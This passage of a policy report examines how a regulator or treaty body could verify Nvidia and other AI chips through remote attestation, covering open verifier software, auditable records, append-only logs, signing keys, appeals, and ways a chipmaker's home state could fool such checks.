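If BIS can't hire enough engineers, it could pay a company to run the system. Avellar argues that the most workable methods today rely on private companies alongside BIS, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. Exporters could do the checking, or BIS could accredit independent auditors to do it, although no accreditation scheme exists yet.

Leaving the checks to exporters would bring back the weakness of the present arrangement, in which Nvidia judges its own chips. An independent contractor would be better, provided that BIS kept control of the parts that determine the verdict:

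| BIS keeps | The contractor does |
|---|---|
| The appraisal policy and the list of accepted root certificates | Runs the servers and fixes faults |
| The key that signs verdicts | Maintains the mirror |
| The register, and the choice of nonces | Sends the nonces and collects the replies |
| Decisions about penalties | Handles the first contact with operators |
| A complete copy of the evidence | Answers technical questions |

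If BIS kept the signing key but signed whatever the contractor sent, a dishonest employee could still turn a fail into a pass. To prevent this, BIS would have to repeat the appraisals from the raw evidence. At a tenth of a second each, a million appraisals take about 28 hours on one processor core, or seven hours on four. BIS could therefore recheck every verdict overnight on a desktop computer instead of relying on a sample.

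If BIS chose the nonces, it could also detect missing evidence, because it would know which chips it had challenged. The contractor couldn't leave out chips that failed without BIS noticing, but it could still falsely claim that an operator never replied. To settle such disputes, operators could send a copy of their evidence directly to BIS.

The contractor would also need to be independent of the companies it checked. Many firms with the right skills sell services to Nvidia or cloud companies, and BIS would have to exclude them or accept some conflict of interest. BIS would still need a few engineers of its own to run the overnight recheck and spot the contractor's mistakes. In the 100,000-chip unit, a contractor could take over most of the ten engineering posts and the ten security posts, but hardly any of the policy work.

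## Open verifier software and results that others can audit

If a regulator runs its own verifier, chip owners must take its verdicts on trust, much as BIS now takes Nvidia's. A neocloud in Malaysia could lose its licence because of a program it had never seen. The regulator can avoid this by using software that anyone can inspect and keeping records detailed enough for an auditor to repeat any appraisal.

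### How Veraison works

Veraison is a set of components for building verifiers, with an open-source licence that lets anyone use and change the code. The project began inside the chip designer Arm, according to Arm's *Veraison*, and now belongs to the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group.

In the first of two stages, the chipmaker or someone acting for it submits root certificates and reference values in CoRIM, the compact file format that Nvidia uses for its network cards. Project Veraison decodes the file with a separate plug-in for each type of device, then stores its contents.

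In the second stage, someone submits evidence. The plug-in reads the measurements, works out which certificates and reference values apply, checks the signature and compares the measurements with the reference values. The policy engine then applies the verifier owner's rules, and the signer signs the attestation result. The table shows what a regulator would need in each part to check Nvidia GPUs.

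| Part | What the regulator would supply | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate store | Nvidia's root certificates | Yes, Nvidia publishes them |
| Reference value store | The manifests from the regulator's mirror | Yes, but in another format |
| Plug-in | Code that reads GPU evidence | No |
| Policy engine | Rules on firmware versions and licensed chips | The engine exists, but the regulator must write the rules |
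| Signer | The regulator's own key | The signer exists, but the regulator must create the key |

### No plug-in for AI chips

Veraison can't yet appraise evidence from a GPU or other AI accelerator. In September 2025, its documentation listed support for evidence from TPMs and two Arm security designs. Oracle (2025) had also presented a plug-in for SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines.

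Developers at an IETF hackathon linked Veraison to Nvidia's RIM Service and AMD's certificate service, but their code only passes certificates and reference values on to other verifiers. Later IETF slides label it experimental. Nvidia also uses Veraison's libraries to produce the manifests for its network cards.

A regulator could have the missing plug-in written, as Oracle did for AMD's processors. The programmers would have to convert Nvidia's GPU manifests, which use the older SWID format, or extend Veraison to read them. They could borrow from Nvidia's open-source verifier, which already makes the comparison.

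They would also need to strengthen the rest of the system. Project Veraison says its reference implementations will not be of production quality, and its packaged test version can't handle high traffic.

Adapting Nvidia's own tool would be quicker for a regulator that checks only Nvidia chips. Veraison becomes more attractive when the regulator also has to check chips from AMD or Google, because adding a chipmaker requires a new plug-in but not a new policy engine, signer or archive.

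### The result formats and their status

Veraison issues its verdicts in a format that the IETF is still developing. The format has three layers, and only the first is a finished standard.

| Layer | What it defines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Attestation Token (EAT, RFC 9711) | A signed container for statements about a device | Proposed Standard, published April 2025 |
| Attestation Results for Secure Interactions (AR4SI) | Graded claims about how far to trust a device | Working group draft, May 2026 |
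| EAT Attestation Results (EAR) | The layout of a complete verdict | Working group draft, May 2026 |

IETF drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them, and both of these were due to expire in November 2026. A lapsed draft can be revived. Voit and colleagues let an earlier version of AR4SI lapse in February 2026 and issued a new one in May. A regulator should not write a draft's details into a regulation, because the next version may change them. Each EAR result carries a tag with the draft's version number, so anyone reading archived results can at least tell which rules applied.

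In AR4SI, the verifier gives each aspect of a device, such as its hardware or its configuration, a number that falls into one of four tiers. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, define them as follows:

| Tier | Standard values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1, 0 and 1 | The verifier makes no claim |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | The verifier supports trust in this aspect |
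| Warning | 32 to 95 | The verifier has found a reason for caution |
| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

A verifier can use other negative numbers to give reasons that the standard does not list. The three values for "none" are worth recording separately in a regulator's records. A 0 means the evidence was insufficient, a 1 means it contained something the verifier couldn't evaluate, and a −1 means the verifier itself malfunctioned, which the operator should not have to answer for.

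In EAR, the verifier combines the grades into an overall status, which can't be better than the worst grade. *EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a device with good hardware and a recognised identity but unauthorised code in memory. The code gets a 96, so the whole device is contraindicated.

The grades suit an official who has to decide quickly about chips from several makers. Voit and colleagues keep the claims few because they expect that raw supporting data would mostly be unusable to the recipient. An auditor does need that data, and EAR can serve both readers because it has an optional field for the complete evidence.

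### A sample result for a GPU

Staff at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have proposed a version of EAR for Intel servers with Nvidia GPUs. The IETF working group has not adopted this individual proposal. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes a full sample. The first three rows below come from the part on the whole server, and the rest come from the part on the GPU.

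| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `ear_verifier_id` | A developer's address and "v1.23.0" | Who made the verifier, and which build ran |
| `nbf` and `exp` | 2 December 2025, 21:13, and eight hours later | When the result is valid |
| `ear_raw_evidence` | A long string of encoded text | The evidence as submitted |
| `eat_profile` | A tag for Nvidia's GPU format of May 2026 | How to read the GPU fields |
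| `ear_status` | Affirming | The overall verdict on the GPU |
| `ear_nvidia_purpose` | CC-Bounce-Buffer | The use this result is for, so that nobody reuses it for another |
| `ear_trustworthiness_vector` | Configuration 2, executables 2, hardware 2 | The graded claims |
| `ear_appraisal_policy_ids` | Two names, one of them an NRAS address | The policies applied |
| `eat_nonce` | 64 characters | The nonce in the GPU's evidence |
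| `signature_verified`, `parsed`, `nonce_match` | All true | The basic checks on the evidence |
| `cert_chain` | Four certificates, all "valid" and "good" | The chain from Nvidia's root, with expiry dates and revocation status |
| `akpub` | A public key | The key that checks the GPU's signature |
| `ear_nvidia_rims` | "ID-Driver" and "ID-Vbios", with their certificates | The manifests fetched and verified |
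| `matched_env` | Two components | Parts whose measurements match the manifests |
| `unmatched_env` | The fuses and some firmware | Parts that the manifests don't cover |
| `mismatched_env` | Empty | Parts that contradict the manifests |
| `cert_chain_dti_match` | True | Measurements in the chip's certificates match the manifests |
| `oemid` and `hwmodel` | 5703 and GH100 | The maker and the model |

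The values are illustrative, not output from a real check. The model field decodes to GH100, a Hopper chip, while the listed components belong to GB100, a Blackwell chip. Another field dates the result to October 2022, three years before it becomes valid.

Even so, the sample shows that a one-word verdict can leave out a lot. The GPU's status is "affirming", although the verifier found no reference values for its fuses, the permanent settings burned into the chip. The Intel processor in the same server has the same status, although its firmware is listed as out of date, with two security advisories. Both verdicts may be reasonable for a cloud customer, but a regulator might want a warning in either case.

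The GPU also gets no grade for instance identity, the AR4SI claim that the verifier recognises the individual device. An export authority would need that grade and could assign it by looking up the chip in its own register.

Under the proposal, the GPU's status comes from Nvidia's verifier, so the combined result would repeat Nvidia's judgement. A regulator could use the same fields for its own verifier's output.

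EAR can also include a location. *Geographic Attestation Results* (Richardson, 2026) proposes a common way to state it, however the verifier determined it.

### Why a signature isn't enough

The regulator's signature on a result shows whose key signed it and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the verdict is correct, because the verifier would sign a wrong verdict in the same way.

The build number doesn't solve this, because the verifier itself writes it into the result, and a modified verifier could still write "v1.23.0". Sokolov (2026) similarly points out in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that the signature on a log of an AI agent's actions shows which key the software held but doesn't identify the software.

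One remedy is to run the verifier in an attested enclave, whose contents the hardware can measure and report, as Nvidia does with NRAS. A regulator could then put a hash of each result into the enclave's signed report, which would tie the result to a particular program.

Sokolov tested this kind of link on an emulated TPM. The check rejected a forged outcome presented with a genuine report, and it also rejected a replayed old report. The experiment used a simplified verifier and no real security hardware, so it shows that the method works in principle but not how well it would resist an attack.

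Attesting the verifier does not show that its inputs are correct. An attested verifier can still give the wrong verdict if someone supplies an old policy or an outdated revocation response. An auditor has to repeat the appraisal to find such errors.

### What the record must hold

An appraisal is a calculation, so the same inputs should always give the same verdict:

V = B(E, n, C, M, R, t, P)

Here B is the software build, E the evidence, n the nonce, C the certificates, M the manifests, R the revocation answers, t the time of appraisal and P the policy. If the record lacks any of them, the auditor has to guess, and a different verdict may only mean a wrong guess. The sample result would not be enough:

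| Input | Why the auditor needs it | What the sample contains |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | To recheck the chip's signature and measurements | All of it, in an optional field |
| Nonce | To rule out an old report | The nonce |
| Certificates | To trace the chip's key to Nvidia's root | Their status and expiry dates |
| Manifest hashes | To find the exact files used | Only the manifests' names |
| Revocation answers | To confirm what Nvidia had signed by that day | Only the word "good" |
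| Time | To decide which certificates were valid | The time |
| Policy version | To apply the right rules | Policy names for the GPU |
| Software build | To run the same program | A version number |

A name is a weak substitute for a hash, because Nvidia or the regulator could later put a different file under the same name. The Microsoft part of the sample already includes a hash of its policy. EAR allows extra fields, so a regulator could add the missing hashes without breaking the format. The regulator would also need to log the nonces it issued, or the auditor couldn't tell whether the regulator or the operator had chosen a nonce.

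The archive would be fairly small. Assuming the evidence, certificates and revocation responses for one check take 20 kilobytes, a million checks a day would produce 7.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. The regulator needs only one copy of each manifest, since thousands of records can refer to it by its hash.

### A repeat that agrees and one that doesn't

Suppose a GPU in Malaysia passes a check on 3 March 2027, and an auditor picks the record of that check in February 2028. She hashes the archived manifests, policy and program and confirms that the results match the hashes in the record. She finds the nonce in the regulator's log and sees that it was issued four seconds before the evidence arrived. Then she runs the program with its clock set to 3 March 2027 and gets a pass.

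An auditor rechecking a record from March 2027 has to decide whether to ask if the chip deserved to pass then or if it would pass now. Both questions are useful, but only the first tests the regulator's work. The answers could differ because some certificates behind Nvidia's current manifests expire in late 2027, so the same record could fail if the auditor runs the verifier with the current date. Nvidia might also have found a flaw in the firmware since the original check. Thaler and colleagues describe how an endorser can first declare a measurement trusted and later declare the same measurement untrusted, with a valid signature both times.

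Repeating the checks can expose an error. Suppose that on 1 June the regulator adopts policy 8, which rejects a driver with a known flaw, but one of its four servers doesn't load the new file until 9 June. That server handles 250,000 of the million chips, and 2% of those run the flawed driver. It wrongly passes 5,000 chips a day, which adds up to 40,000 false passes, or 0.5% of all results over the eight days.

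An auditor who reruns 1,000 randomly chosen records from those days has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one error. One record lists a pass under policy 8, but when she reruns it, the chip fails under policy 8 and passes under policy 7. All the discrepancies come from the same server, so the regulator can rerun that server's records to find the other affected chips.

If the server had recorded a hash of the policy file it loaded, the auditor could have seen the mistake without a rerun. The auditor also has to choose the sample herself, since a regulator that knew about the fault could give her only records from the other three servers.

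If an auditor reruns the same verifier, any bugs in it will produce the same wrong results. The auditor should therefore also check some records with a second verifier written by different programmers, such as Nvidia's local one. This second check can't reveal a false reference value that both programs use.

### Matching the program to its source code

Outsiders can read Veraison's source code, but a server runs a compiled program, which is very hard to read. The regulator could publish trustworthy source code and run a different program.

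Reproducible builds make that detectable. The regulator publishes the source code, the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, and the build instructions. Anyone who follows them should get a program that is byte-for-byte identical to the regulator's and so has the same hash. For this to work, programmers have to remove things that vary between builds, such as the build time and folder names.

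An auditor can confirm a verdict by rerunning the published program, whatever program the server ran. But a rerun can't test everything the server's program does. For example, a modified program might leak the list of chips with vulnerable firmware or quietly discard some operators' evidence. To help rule this out, an enclave could report the hash of the running program, and the auditor could compare it with the hash from a public build.

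The regulator gains more from outside reviewers than it loses by publishing code that cheaters can search for mistakes. Nvidia's verifier is already public, and an owner who controls a GPU can study the evidence it produces for as long as they like. The regulator might still keep some policy rules confidential.

### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A regulator could still alter its archive before the auditor arrives. For example, an official who wanted to protect an operator might replace a failing result with a new passing one. If the regulator keeps its results in an append-only log, it can add entries but can't remove any without the auditor being able to detect it.

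The log is a hash tree. If it holds eight results, the log software hashes each one to get h1 to h8, then hashes those hashes in pairs to get h12, h34, h56 and h78. It combines these in the same way to get h1234 and h5678, then hashes those two together to get a single root. Changing any result changes the root.

To prove that result 3 is in the log, the log's operator supplies the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes result 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, then with h12 to get h1234, and finally with h5678. If she gets the published root, result 3 is in the log. She doesn't have to see the other seven results.

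For N entries, the proof needs about log₂ N hashes, rounded up. A million results a day makes 365 million a year, which is between 2²⁸ (268 million) and 2²⁹ (537 million). A proof after one year therefore has up to 29 hashes, or 928 bytes with SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. After ten years, a proof would have up to 32 hashes, or 1,024 bytes.

A similar short proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in their original order. An auditor who saved yesterday's root would notice if anyone had removed or replaced an entry.

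The IETF's work on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is a good model for dividing the roles between the regulator and whoever runs the log. In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which adds it to a log and returns a signed receipt proving that the statement is there. Anyone who has the statement and the receipt can check them without contacting the log. Here the regulator would be the issuer, and a separate body such as an audit office could run the log. A chipmaker could log its certificates in the same way.

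The regulator would need to address two weaknesses in the log. The log's operator could keep two versions and show one root to the auditor and another to the chip owners. To prevent this, several independent organisations should receive and countersign each day's root. The regulator could also omit an inconvenient result. If it logged each nonce when issuing it, an omission would show up as a nonce with no result by the deadline. Logging the nonces would double the number of entries and add one hash to each proof.

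### Keeping the records confidential

The regulator can't publish the records themselves, because thieves and foreign intelligence services could use them. Fossati and colleagues also warn of privacy problems when a result includes the raw evidence.

It can publish a commitment to each record:

c = SHA-256(r, record)

Here r is 32 random bytes that the regulator keeps with the record. The public log contains only c, which reveals nothing useful about the record's contents. An auditor who receives r and the record can compute c and find it in the log. If c were computed without r, an outsider could guess the contents of a simple record, such as one with only a known chip number, a date and either "pass" or "fail", by hashing both versions and seeing which matched.

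Each operator would receive the full records for its own chips. An audit office could see every operator's records under the rules it already uses for secret material, and the public would see only commitments and totals. If a law later required the regulator to delete old records, it could erase each record and its r without changing the log.

### The regulator's signing key

Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could give a smuggled chip a valid pass. The regulator should keep the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs data without releasing the key.

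The regulator should also use two levels of key. The root key stays offline in a safe, and using it requires, say, any three of five named officials. Every 90 days, the officials use it to certify a new working key, which signs the daily results. If the working key leaks, they revoke it and certify another, and recipients keep the root key they already trust.

The log limits what a thief can do in the meantime. If customs officers and licensing staff reject any result without a log receipt, the thief has to put the false pass in the log, where the regulator can find it by comparing the night's entries with its own database. The receipts also prove that the regulator logged the older results before the theft. Without that proof, it might have to doubt every result signed with the stolen key.

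An intruder who could send the module false results to sign might not need to steal the key. Many modules can count how often they use a key, and the regulator could check that this count matches the number of results in the log. The regulator itself could still sign a false verdict, so the auditor needs the records.

### How an operator could contest a failed check

Voit and colleagues advise a party that refuses a device to tell the device why. For a regulator, this means sending the operator the full record of a failed check, including the step that failed. EAR helps because it has separate fields for what the chip reported and what the verifier concluded, and the operator may dispute only the verifier's conclusion.

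The operator could then run the public verifier on the record. If the record passes, the regulator has made a mistake and should correct it at once. If the record fails again, the operator can still argue that the failure has an innocent cause, such as the memory repairs on some Hopper GPUs, or that Nvidia published a wrong reference value. Nvidia would have to confirm either explanation, because the operator can't prove it alone.

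The regulator should also offer a second check with a new nonce, but a pass on the second check doesn't prove that the first result was wrong, because the operator may have reinstalled the approved firmware in between. Someone outside the enforcement team should therefore decide the appeal on the original record.

The regulator could suspend fines during the appeal but still send an inspector, since a cheating operator might use the delay to move chips. If the operator wins, the regulator should leave the original log entry in place and add a correction that refers to it.

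Secret flaws are harder to handle fairly. Suppose Nvidia confidentially warns the regulator that owners can forge the measurements of one firmware version, and the regulator starts rejecting that version. An operator using it will see that it is no longer acceptable but not why. A reviewer with security clearance could examine the warning on the operator's behalf. The regulator could also avoid most of these disputes by giving operators a deadline to update before treating the version as a violation.

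When a chip has not replied, there is no evidence to run through the verifier again, and the dispute is about whether the operator answered. The regulator's server could return a signed receipt for each report, with the time and a hash of the evidence, so that the operator could prove it had replied. A server outage could leave an honest operator without a receipt, so the regulator should publish its outages and extend the deadlines they affected.

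## A treaty body checking chips made under one member's law

BIS and Nvidia answer to the same government. If Nvidia refused to publish a manifest, Congress could pass a law requiring it to. A treaty body would lack that power, because a chipmaker answers to the state where it is headquartered. That state would also be a member of the treaty, with chips of its own for the body to check.

Suppose the United States, China and eight other countries agreed to limit the largest AI training runs and declare their big data centres. A treaty body could check the Nvidia GPUs in those centres with the same ten steps an export authority would use. But China would have to accept certificates from a company under American law, and it might reasonably question whether it could trust them.

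### What the body would gain

If the treaty body ran its own verifier, it could apply a single appraisal policy that all members had agreed on, so a given driver version would get the same result in Virginia and Shanghai. If each member judged the others by its own policy, the United States could accept a version that China rejected, and neither would have to give way.

The body would also hold its own record. If one member accused another of running forbidden firmware, the body could show the chip's signed report. Without that report, the accusation might rest on intelligence that the accuser would not share.

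Every member could use the same published data. If the chipmaker gave one member a different manifest for a driver than it gave the others, the members could discover this in seconds by comparing hashes. The home state would therefore have to deceive every member at once for a false manifest to go undetected.

### How a home state could deceive the verifier

The home state could press the chipmaker to certify devices that don't exist. Suppose the chipmaker builds 100,000 chips for its own country. The government puts 90,000 in a declared data centre and 10,000 in a secret one. To hide the shortfall, the chipmaker certifies 10,000 extra keys and loads them onto an ordinary server in the declared data centre.

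When the treaty body sends its nonces, the server signs 10,000 reports. It can copy the right measurements from a genuine chip of the same model. Each certificate leads back to the chipmaker's real root, the revocation service returns "good", and the measurements match the manifests. The body's software would pass all 100,000.

The home state could also have the chipmaker sign altered firmware. The chipmaker would publish a matching manifest, so any chip running the new version would pass. In the home state's own data centres, the altered firmware might report that debugging was off when it was on. In a rival's data centres, it might leak data or shut the chips down on command.

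Finally, the home state could order the chipmaker to revoke the certificates of a rival's chips. Sound chips would then fail verification, and the rival would appear to be cheating. A buyer state couldn't give that order and would have to break into the hardware to get the same result.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers it unlikely that rival states would trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own governments. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a backdoor so that US agencies could access voice messages. The chip never caught on, partly because of privacy fears.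 Because the US government proposed the backdoor openly, the case shows that a state may want access through hardware, but it is not evidence that a state has secretly forced a chipmaker to provide it.

The home state could also lose if a false certificate came to light, because foreign customers might stop buying the chipmaker's products and the treaty could collapse. Cankaya uses a rule from cryptography for an adversary who wants to stay hidden. Cheating is not worthwhile if pC > G, where p is the chance of detection, C the loss from getting caught and G the expected gain. If a secret data centre is worth 10 to the home state and the state would lose 50 if caught, the treaty body needs a detection chance above 20%. Relying on the chipmaker's certificates adds almost nothing to the chance of detecting this kind of fraud, so the body needs other methods to reach that level.

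### China's questions to Nvidia

A state that buys chips may distrust their foreign maker, as China's treatment of Nvidia shows. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit documents. It said American AI experts had revealed mature tracking, location and remote-shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

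The regulator also cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Washington wanted these features for catching smugglers, but to Beijing they looked like a possible weapon. The Chip Security Act, then two months old, would require location verification. Representative Bill Foster, one of the lawmakers behind the proposal, had said many chips already contained the technology for it, according to a Vietnamese report, dientuungdung.vn's *Chip AI H20 của Nvidia bị giám sát gắt gao*.

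A social media account reportedly linked to Chinese state television claimed that hardware backdoors could shut down Nvidia's H20 chip remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors, according to dientuungdung.vn's *Nvidia phản bác cáo buộc bảo mật từ Trung Quốc*.

None of this shows that the H20 had a backdoor. The regulator's statement relied on what Americans had said and presented no technical findings of its own. Beijing may also have had commercial reasons to discourage purchases, but the distrust has consequences whatever its motive. The US president approved sales of a more powerful chip, the H200, to China in 2026, yet Nvidia said in an August filing that it had sold only a small quantity there because the Chinese government restricts such sales. Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*, a Romanian report drawing on the Associated Press, describes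 the filing.

Attestation could not have settled the dispute. A pass shows only that a chip runs firmware Nvidia has approved, and China was asking whether Nvidia had approved something harmful.

### Sharing control of the keys

O'Gara and colleagues propose building verification on features that many chips already have, such as secure boot and trusted execution environments (protected areas like Intel's enclaves). The main advantage is speed, because a hardware change could take years to reach production, and chipmakers are meanwhile producing more and more chips without special governance features. A firmware update could reach at least some of the chips already in use.

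They also suggest keeping each chip's public key in a registry, so that a verifier can check the chip's reports against an ownership record. A treaty body that kept the registry would notice if the chipmaker later certified a second key for a registered chip, but not if the first key was already false when it was registered.

It also matters a lot to a treaty body whether each chip generates its own private key. O'Gara and colleagues prefer that it does, because a factory that generates the key and copies it onto the chip has to be trusted to delete the original. If the home state kept copies of the factory's keys, it could forge reports that appear to come from real chips in a rival's data centre. If every chip generated its own key, the home state could still certify extra devices but could not impersonate existing ones.

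To keep a government from abusing the system, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could reject any update to the verification mechanism unless several countries had agreed to it. Suppose five states hold signing keys and the chip requires three signatures. The home state would then need two others to sign its altered firmware, and any three members could block an update by refusing to sign it. If the chip required all five signatures, a single state could block an urgent security fix.

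This is the best protection that existing features could offer against altered firmware, but it assumes that the signers can tell what they are signing. The proposal limits what the chipmaker's keys can do after manufacture but still depends on the chipmaker having built the signature check honestly. The home state could order a hidden exception to that check. O'Gara and colleagues focus on a different adversary, the chip's owner, who might tamper with the hardware or extract its key.

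### Opening the hardware to other states

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states watch the manufacturing itself. In the flexHEG design, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor. All data to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can sign claims about the chip's work. If anyone opens the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key that signs those claims.

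The guarantee processor's design would be open source, so that any member could study it. Publishing the design wouldn't show that the factory had followed it, so Petrie and colleagues add supply-chain oversight that satisfies all the parties. Experts from rival states would review the design decisions together, and laboratories would take sample components apart to compare them with the documents. An international body would register all powerful AI chips in a database and monitor the factories that could make more.

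If this worked, the body would no longer have to take the chipmaker's word for the root key. Inspectors could watch the factory load or certify the keys and count the devices as they left. Their presence would make it much harder to issue ten thousand extra certificates. Changes to the rules that the devices enforce would need signatures from certain important states or from a large majority of members.

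The inspectors might still miss a well-hidden flaw. Cankaya cites researchers who built a malicious circuit by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and Cankaya says they failed with all but extremely minimal chips. The guarantee processor would be simpler than a GPU but much more complex than those chips.

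Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty might have to begin with chips made before any international scrutiny, and concede that such a system would not be entirely trustworthy. They would use it as a temporary measure, alongside inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and espionage. A state with its own chip factories could also leave the scheme gradually by making chips without the guarantee processor.

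### Checking the traffic instead of the chip

Cankaya avoids the root key altogether. In the MIRI design, nobody asks an AI chip to vouch for itself. Inspectors instead treat the data centre as a sealed space and record what goes in and out:

1. Workers install a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, on the outside connection of each group of chips. A group might contain a few hundred.
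2. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifying state. Each hash commits the owner to that data without revealing it.
3. The owner stores the traffic itself, or keeps the means to reproduce it exactly.
4. Later, the verifying state picks some hashes at random. The owner feeds the matching traffic into a small, isolated group of computers in the same building.
5. These computers confirm that the traffic matches the hashes, then repeat the AI computation to see whether it produces the recorded output. If they agree, they release a short verdict.

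The isolated group would include at least three systems, each built from different parts. The owner's state would trust one, the verifying state another, and a third party the last. If the systems disagreed, no verdict would be sent out of the building and an investigation would begin.

Repeating the computation requires powerful AI chips, which again raises the question of whose chips to trust. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple processor in control of each AI chip. The processor gives the chip the inputs but withholds the answer the owner claimed, so a rigged chip can't copy it. The processor then compares the two answers itself.

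Both sides would only have to inspect the simplest parts. An optical splitter, for example, sends a copy of a signal to each side and can be two glass fibres fused together. The home state could not forge the tap's hashes, whatever it ordered its chipmaker to do.

In exchange, the members would have to accept far more intrusion. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring of everyone who enters the data centre, of the cables to the taps, and of suspicious radio or sound signals from the servers. The taps show what the chips computed but, unlike attestation, can't identify the chips or their firmware.

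Cankaya's basic case has two rival powers, each with a processor that it trusts. In a body with ten members, a member without a chip industry would have to choose whose processor to trust, and would then be relying on an ally instead of the chipmaker.

### What could be ready first

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. The table applies those ratings to the three approaches. The paper does not rate network taps, so the table's last entry is based on Cankaya's own list of unsolved problems.

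| Approach | What it assumes about the chipmaker's root key | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chip features | The chipmaker certifies only genuine chips | Near-term with commercial attestation; needs research to resist states |
| flexHEG | Other states have watched how the keys and devices were made | Needs research |
| Network taps | Nothing | Working draft; some parts not yet built or tested |

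The paper cites an estimate that features built into chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. On that schedule, a treaty signed today could not rely on them until between 2032 and 2034.

Cankaya wants a system that members could deploy in weeks or months, at under 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally under 1%. Much of the equipment is already on sale, and stock exchanges use network taps today. One key component is a filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic. A treaty would probably require this filter to be built in fixed circuitry, but nobody has done that yet. Engineers still have to test whether optical splitters work reliably at the speeds of the fastest connections between AI chips.

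*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as deployable now and a chip registry as near-term, so a new treaty body would probably start with published data, a registry and inspectors. The inspectors would matter most in the chipmaker's home state, because physically counting the chips could expose the 10,000 missing chips that the software had passed.

The paper also suggests aiming for hardware on which an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find later, rather than for perfect security. The International Atomic Energy Agency takes this approach with nuclear material. Among threats from states, the paper considers a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture more serious than attacks on individual chips, which do not scale.

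### Chips made in China

Nvidia's published data covers only Nvidia's chips. If China keeps restricting chip imports, Chinese data centres will probably fill with Chinese accelerators, and a treaty body would need data on those too. Assessments of Chinese chipmaking differ widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites one that puts it generations behind in key segments and another that describes Chinese designs as close to recent Western ones.

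Whether Chinese accelerator makers publish enough for a foreign verifier is an open question, and negotiators shouldn't assume an answer in either direction. They would need to establish whether each maker provides:

- a private key in every chip, and a signed report that includes the verifier's nonce
- a root certificate, and a certificate for each chip
- signed reference values for each firmware version
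- revocation data that a foreign body can obtain
- documentation of the report's format and of what each measurement means.

The body could test this with one chip of each model. Its engineers would try to complete the ten steps using only public data, and note where they had to stop. If the only problem was missing reference values, the maker could publish them within weeks. If the chip had no signing key, publishing more data would not help, and the body would have to rely on inspectors or network taps until the maker replaced the hardware.

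If the treaty body could check American chips remotely but not Chinese ones, the United States would reveal more about its data centres than China did and might well refuse to sign. Even if chipmakers in both countries published complete data, the United States would have the same reason to doubt a Chinese root certificate that China has to doubt Nvidia's.

### Terms for deposit, notice and disputes

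A treaty body would need the home state to impose duties on the chipmaker on its behalf, so the treaty would have to spell out those duties. The periods and voting rules below are examples.

Each home state should have its chipmakers deposit their root certificates with the body before checks begin. Nvidia would deposit at least two, since it uses separate roots for its devices and its manifests. Delegates from every member could compare the certificates' fingerprints in the same room and take copies home. The body's verifier would accept only those roots, and a chipmaker would have to give six months' notice before adding one. This would prevent the home state from secretly adding a root or giving different roots to different members, though a false certificate could still be issued under a genuine root.

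The chipmaker should also deposit every manifest and permit the body to keep and copy it, because during a crisis the home state could impose sanctions that forbid the company to serve the body or one of its members. The chipmaker can't deposit revocation data it hasn't yet issued, so the home state should also promise to exempt that data from any sanctions.

New reference values should take effect only after a notice period, say 30 days. If a chipmaker deposited a driver's manifest on 1 March, the body would start to accept that driver on 31 March. It would record a chip that installed the driver early as "pending" instead of failing it. During the notice period, every member could try the driver on its own chips. The home state would have to show any altered firmware to its rivals a month before using it in its data centres, though the notice period would not make the firmware any easier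 to read.

Security fixes need faster approval. If a new firmware version closes a flaw that lets owners forge evidence, a 30-day wait would give them another month to exploit it. The body could accept such a fix immediately for a trial period. A home state might misuse this exception by calling altered firmware an emergency fix, but if the members later rejected the version, the body could use its records to identify the chips that had installed it.

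A chipmaker should be able to revoke certificates immediately, because a leaked key is dangerous from the first day. But if it revoked 50,000 certificates overnight for chips in one rival country, the treaty body should ask why before accusing anyone. The body could mark the chips as unverified and send inspectors while the chipmaker gave its reasons.

The treaty also needs a rule for firmware that one member considers suspicious. Cankaya argues that the parties should agree in advance on escalating steps of disclosure and investigation that end in a finding of either error or malice. If a body treats every bug as cheating, the treaty will soon collapse. If it excuses every anomaly as a bug, cheats have little to fear. A timetable for one dispute might look like this:

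| Day | Step | Status of chips on the new version |
|---|---|---|
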